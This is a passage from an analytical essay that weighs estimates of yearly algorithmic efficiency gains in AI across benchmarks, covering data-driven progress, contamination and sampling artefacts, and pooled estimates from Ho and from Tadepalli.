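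No published study seems to have run this test on compute-equivalent gains. Ho and Berg report a fourfold difference between benchmarks but give no uncertainty interval for it. The nearest attempt is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability separately from benchmarks that large developers advertise and from benchmarks they don't. The estimates were slightly higher on the advertised benchmarks. To see how often chance would produce a gap as large, they split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each of 20 choices of the benchmark that fixes the scale. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so the gap was not statistically significant.

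That procedure compares capability scores rather than gains, and it averages over all models, so opposite differences cancel. If Claude models do unusually well on coding and Gemini models on images, the average gap between coding and image benchmarks could be zero even though the gains of individual models differ a great deal.

Testing many pairs of benchmarks can also turn up differences by chance. The 38 benchmarks in that study form 703 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 35 of them as different even if every gain were the same.

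### Reasons to expect real differences

The strongest reason the estimates disagree is that developers choose data with particular skills in mind. In "Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress", Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of the improvement attributed to algorithms. As Ho summarises the argument in his essay for Epoch AI, developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Surge AI, which supplies such data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

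If Millidge is right, gains should be unequal, because better data often helps with some skills and not others. Byrnes similarly argues that expert-written data improves benchmark scores and practical uses but probably not the prediction of ordinary text. If so, rates based on text prediction should be lower than rates based on benchmarks, and they are (3× compared with 6× to 20×). This is weak evidence, because the benchmark studies also cover later years and Scher's includes distilled models.

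Another reason, suggested by Ho and Berg, is that reasoning training probably works best where a computer can check the answer. A result from the price study by Gundlach and colleagues fits this. Among undominated models, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 with the cost of the test held fixed. On AIME, the same adjustment reduced the rise only from 2.6 to 2.2. Scores on the science test seem to have risen largely because users paid for more computation per answer, and scores on the mathematics test mostly for other reasons. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning raised AIME scores without making the models more expensive to run. But when they looked only at the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, holding the cost fixed changed nothing, so the contrast depends on the sample.

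### Reasons to suspect artefacts

Test questions can leak into training data. This contamination raises a model's score on a benchmark without improving the underlying skill, and converting the score to compute magnifies the effect. At Epoch AI's pooled slopes, contamination that adds ten points to a score would look like a compute-equivalent gain of 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 3.9 on MATH Level 5. When comparing two models of identical ability, equal contamination on the two benchmarks could therefore produce gains that differ by a factor of 1.7. Benchmarks that have been public for years are the most exposed.

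Developers may also tune models to well-known tests, even without a leak. Ho thinks this should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because models that do well on benchmarks usually generalise to some extent, though he wishes he could be more precise. He notes that Ajeya Cotra lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress partly for this reason in a prominent forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and that Tom Davidson made a similar argument in his work on how fast AI could advance.

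Small samples distort the estimates even when the questions are clean. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks. A reference curve fitted to flat data rises too slowly, which makes a modest improvement look like a huge gain. The difference between the estimates for a new benchmark and an older one would then reflect how few strong models evaluators had tested.

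The evaluations also differ. When a model had several scores from different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which gives a popular model tested in many ways more chances of a high score than an obscure one.

Some of these explanations predict different results. If a developer's data improved a skill, the gain should show up on several tests of that skill, including new questions that nobody could have trained on. A gain from a leak would appear on one test and disappear on fresh questions. Noise from a badly fitted curve would often reverse when the analyst changed the reference family. By these criteria, the results for competition mathematics are mixed. Reasoning models made large gains on both MATH Level 5 and Mock AIME, but the two benchmarks ranked in a different order for OpenAI than for Claude.

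### Pooled estimates

Several researchers have summarised the evidence in a single overall estimate. In February 2026, Ho's best guess, based on judgement rather than a formula, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, counting all training compute including post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, gives a narrower range of 2× to 6×.

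Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, averaged four estimates explicitly:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight prices at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, after removing hardware | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Compute for a fixed score in text prediction | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Part of the gain over the LSTM that does not grow with scale | 1.1 | 1/6 |
| Compute for a fixed accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5 | 1/6 |

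The geometric average is 2.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli needs the figure for a model of whether AI could speed up AI research in a self-sustaining way with a fixed stock of chips. Prices have the largest weight in the average because efficiency determines how many automated researchers the chips can run in that model. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

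Three of the four inputs lie between 2.5× and 3.2×, but they measure the running cost of language models, the training of language models and the training of image classifiers, so Byrnes's objection to treating such rates as confirmation of each other applies here too. The fourth, 1.1×, comes from the LSTM experiments, which imply about 2.2× a year at the compute levels Tadepalli considers, but he keeps only the small part that is independent of scale. The text-prediction estimate next to it in the table includes gains that grow with scale, so the average mixes two definitions of progress.

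The interval is also too narrow to represent the disagreement. Tadepalli averages the uncertainty that each source reports but does not account for the differences between the sources' estimates. The resulting distribution therefore assigns almost no probability to 1.1×, one of its four inputs.

The average in this pool depends far more on the choice of sample than on the choice of benchmark. Half of its weight comes from an estimate based on 35 price observations of undominated open-weight models. Replacing that estimate with the figure for all open-weight models on the same benchmark (0.85) would lower the average from 2.5× to 1.3× a year, while switching from GPQA Diamond to AIME within the original sample would hardly change it.

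Ho's 10× and Tadepalli's 2.5× are compatible, since Ho includes post-training and Tadepalli mostly leaves it out. Neither is a forecast for any single benchmark. Multiplying a model's training compute by Ho's 10× to predict its score a year later would probably give too high a score on tests such as GeoBench, where reasoning training brought no improvement.
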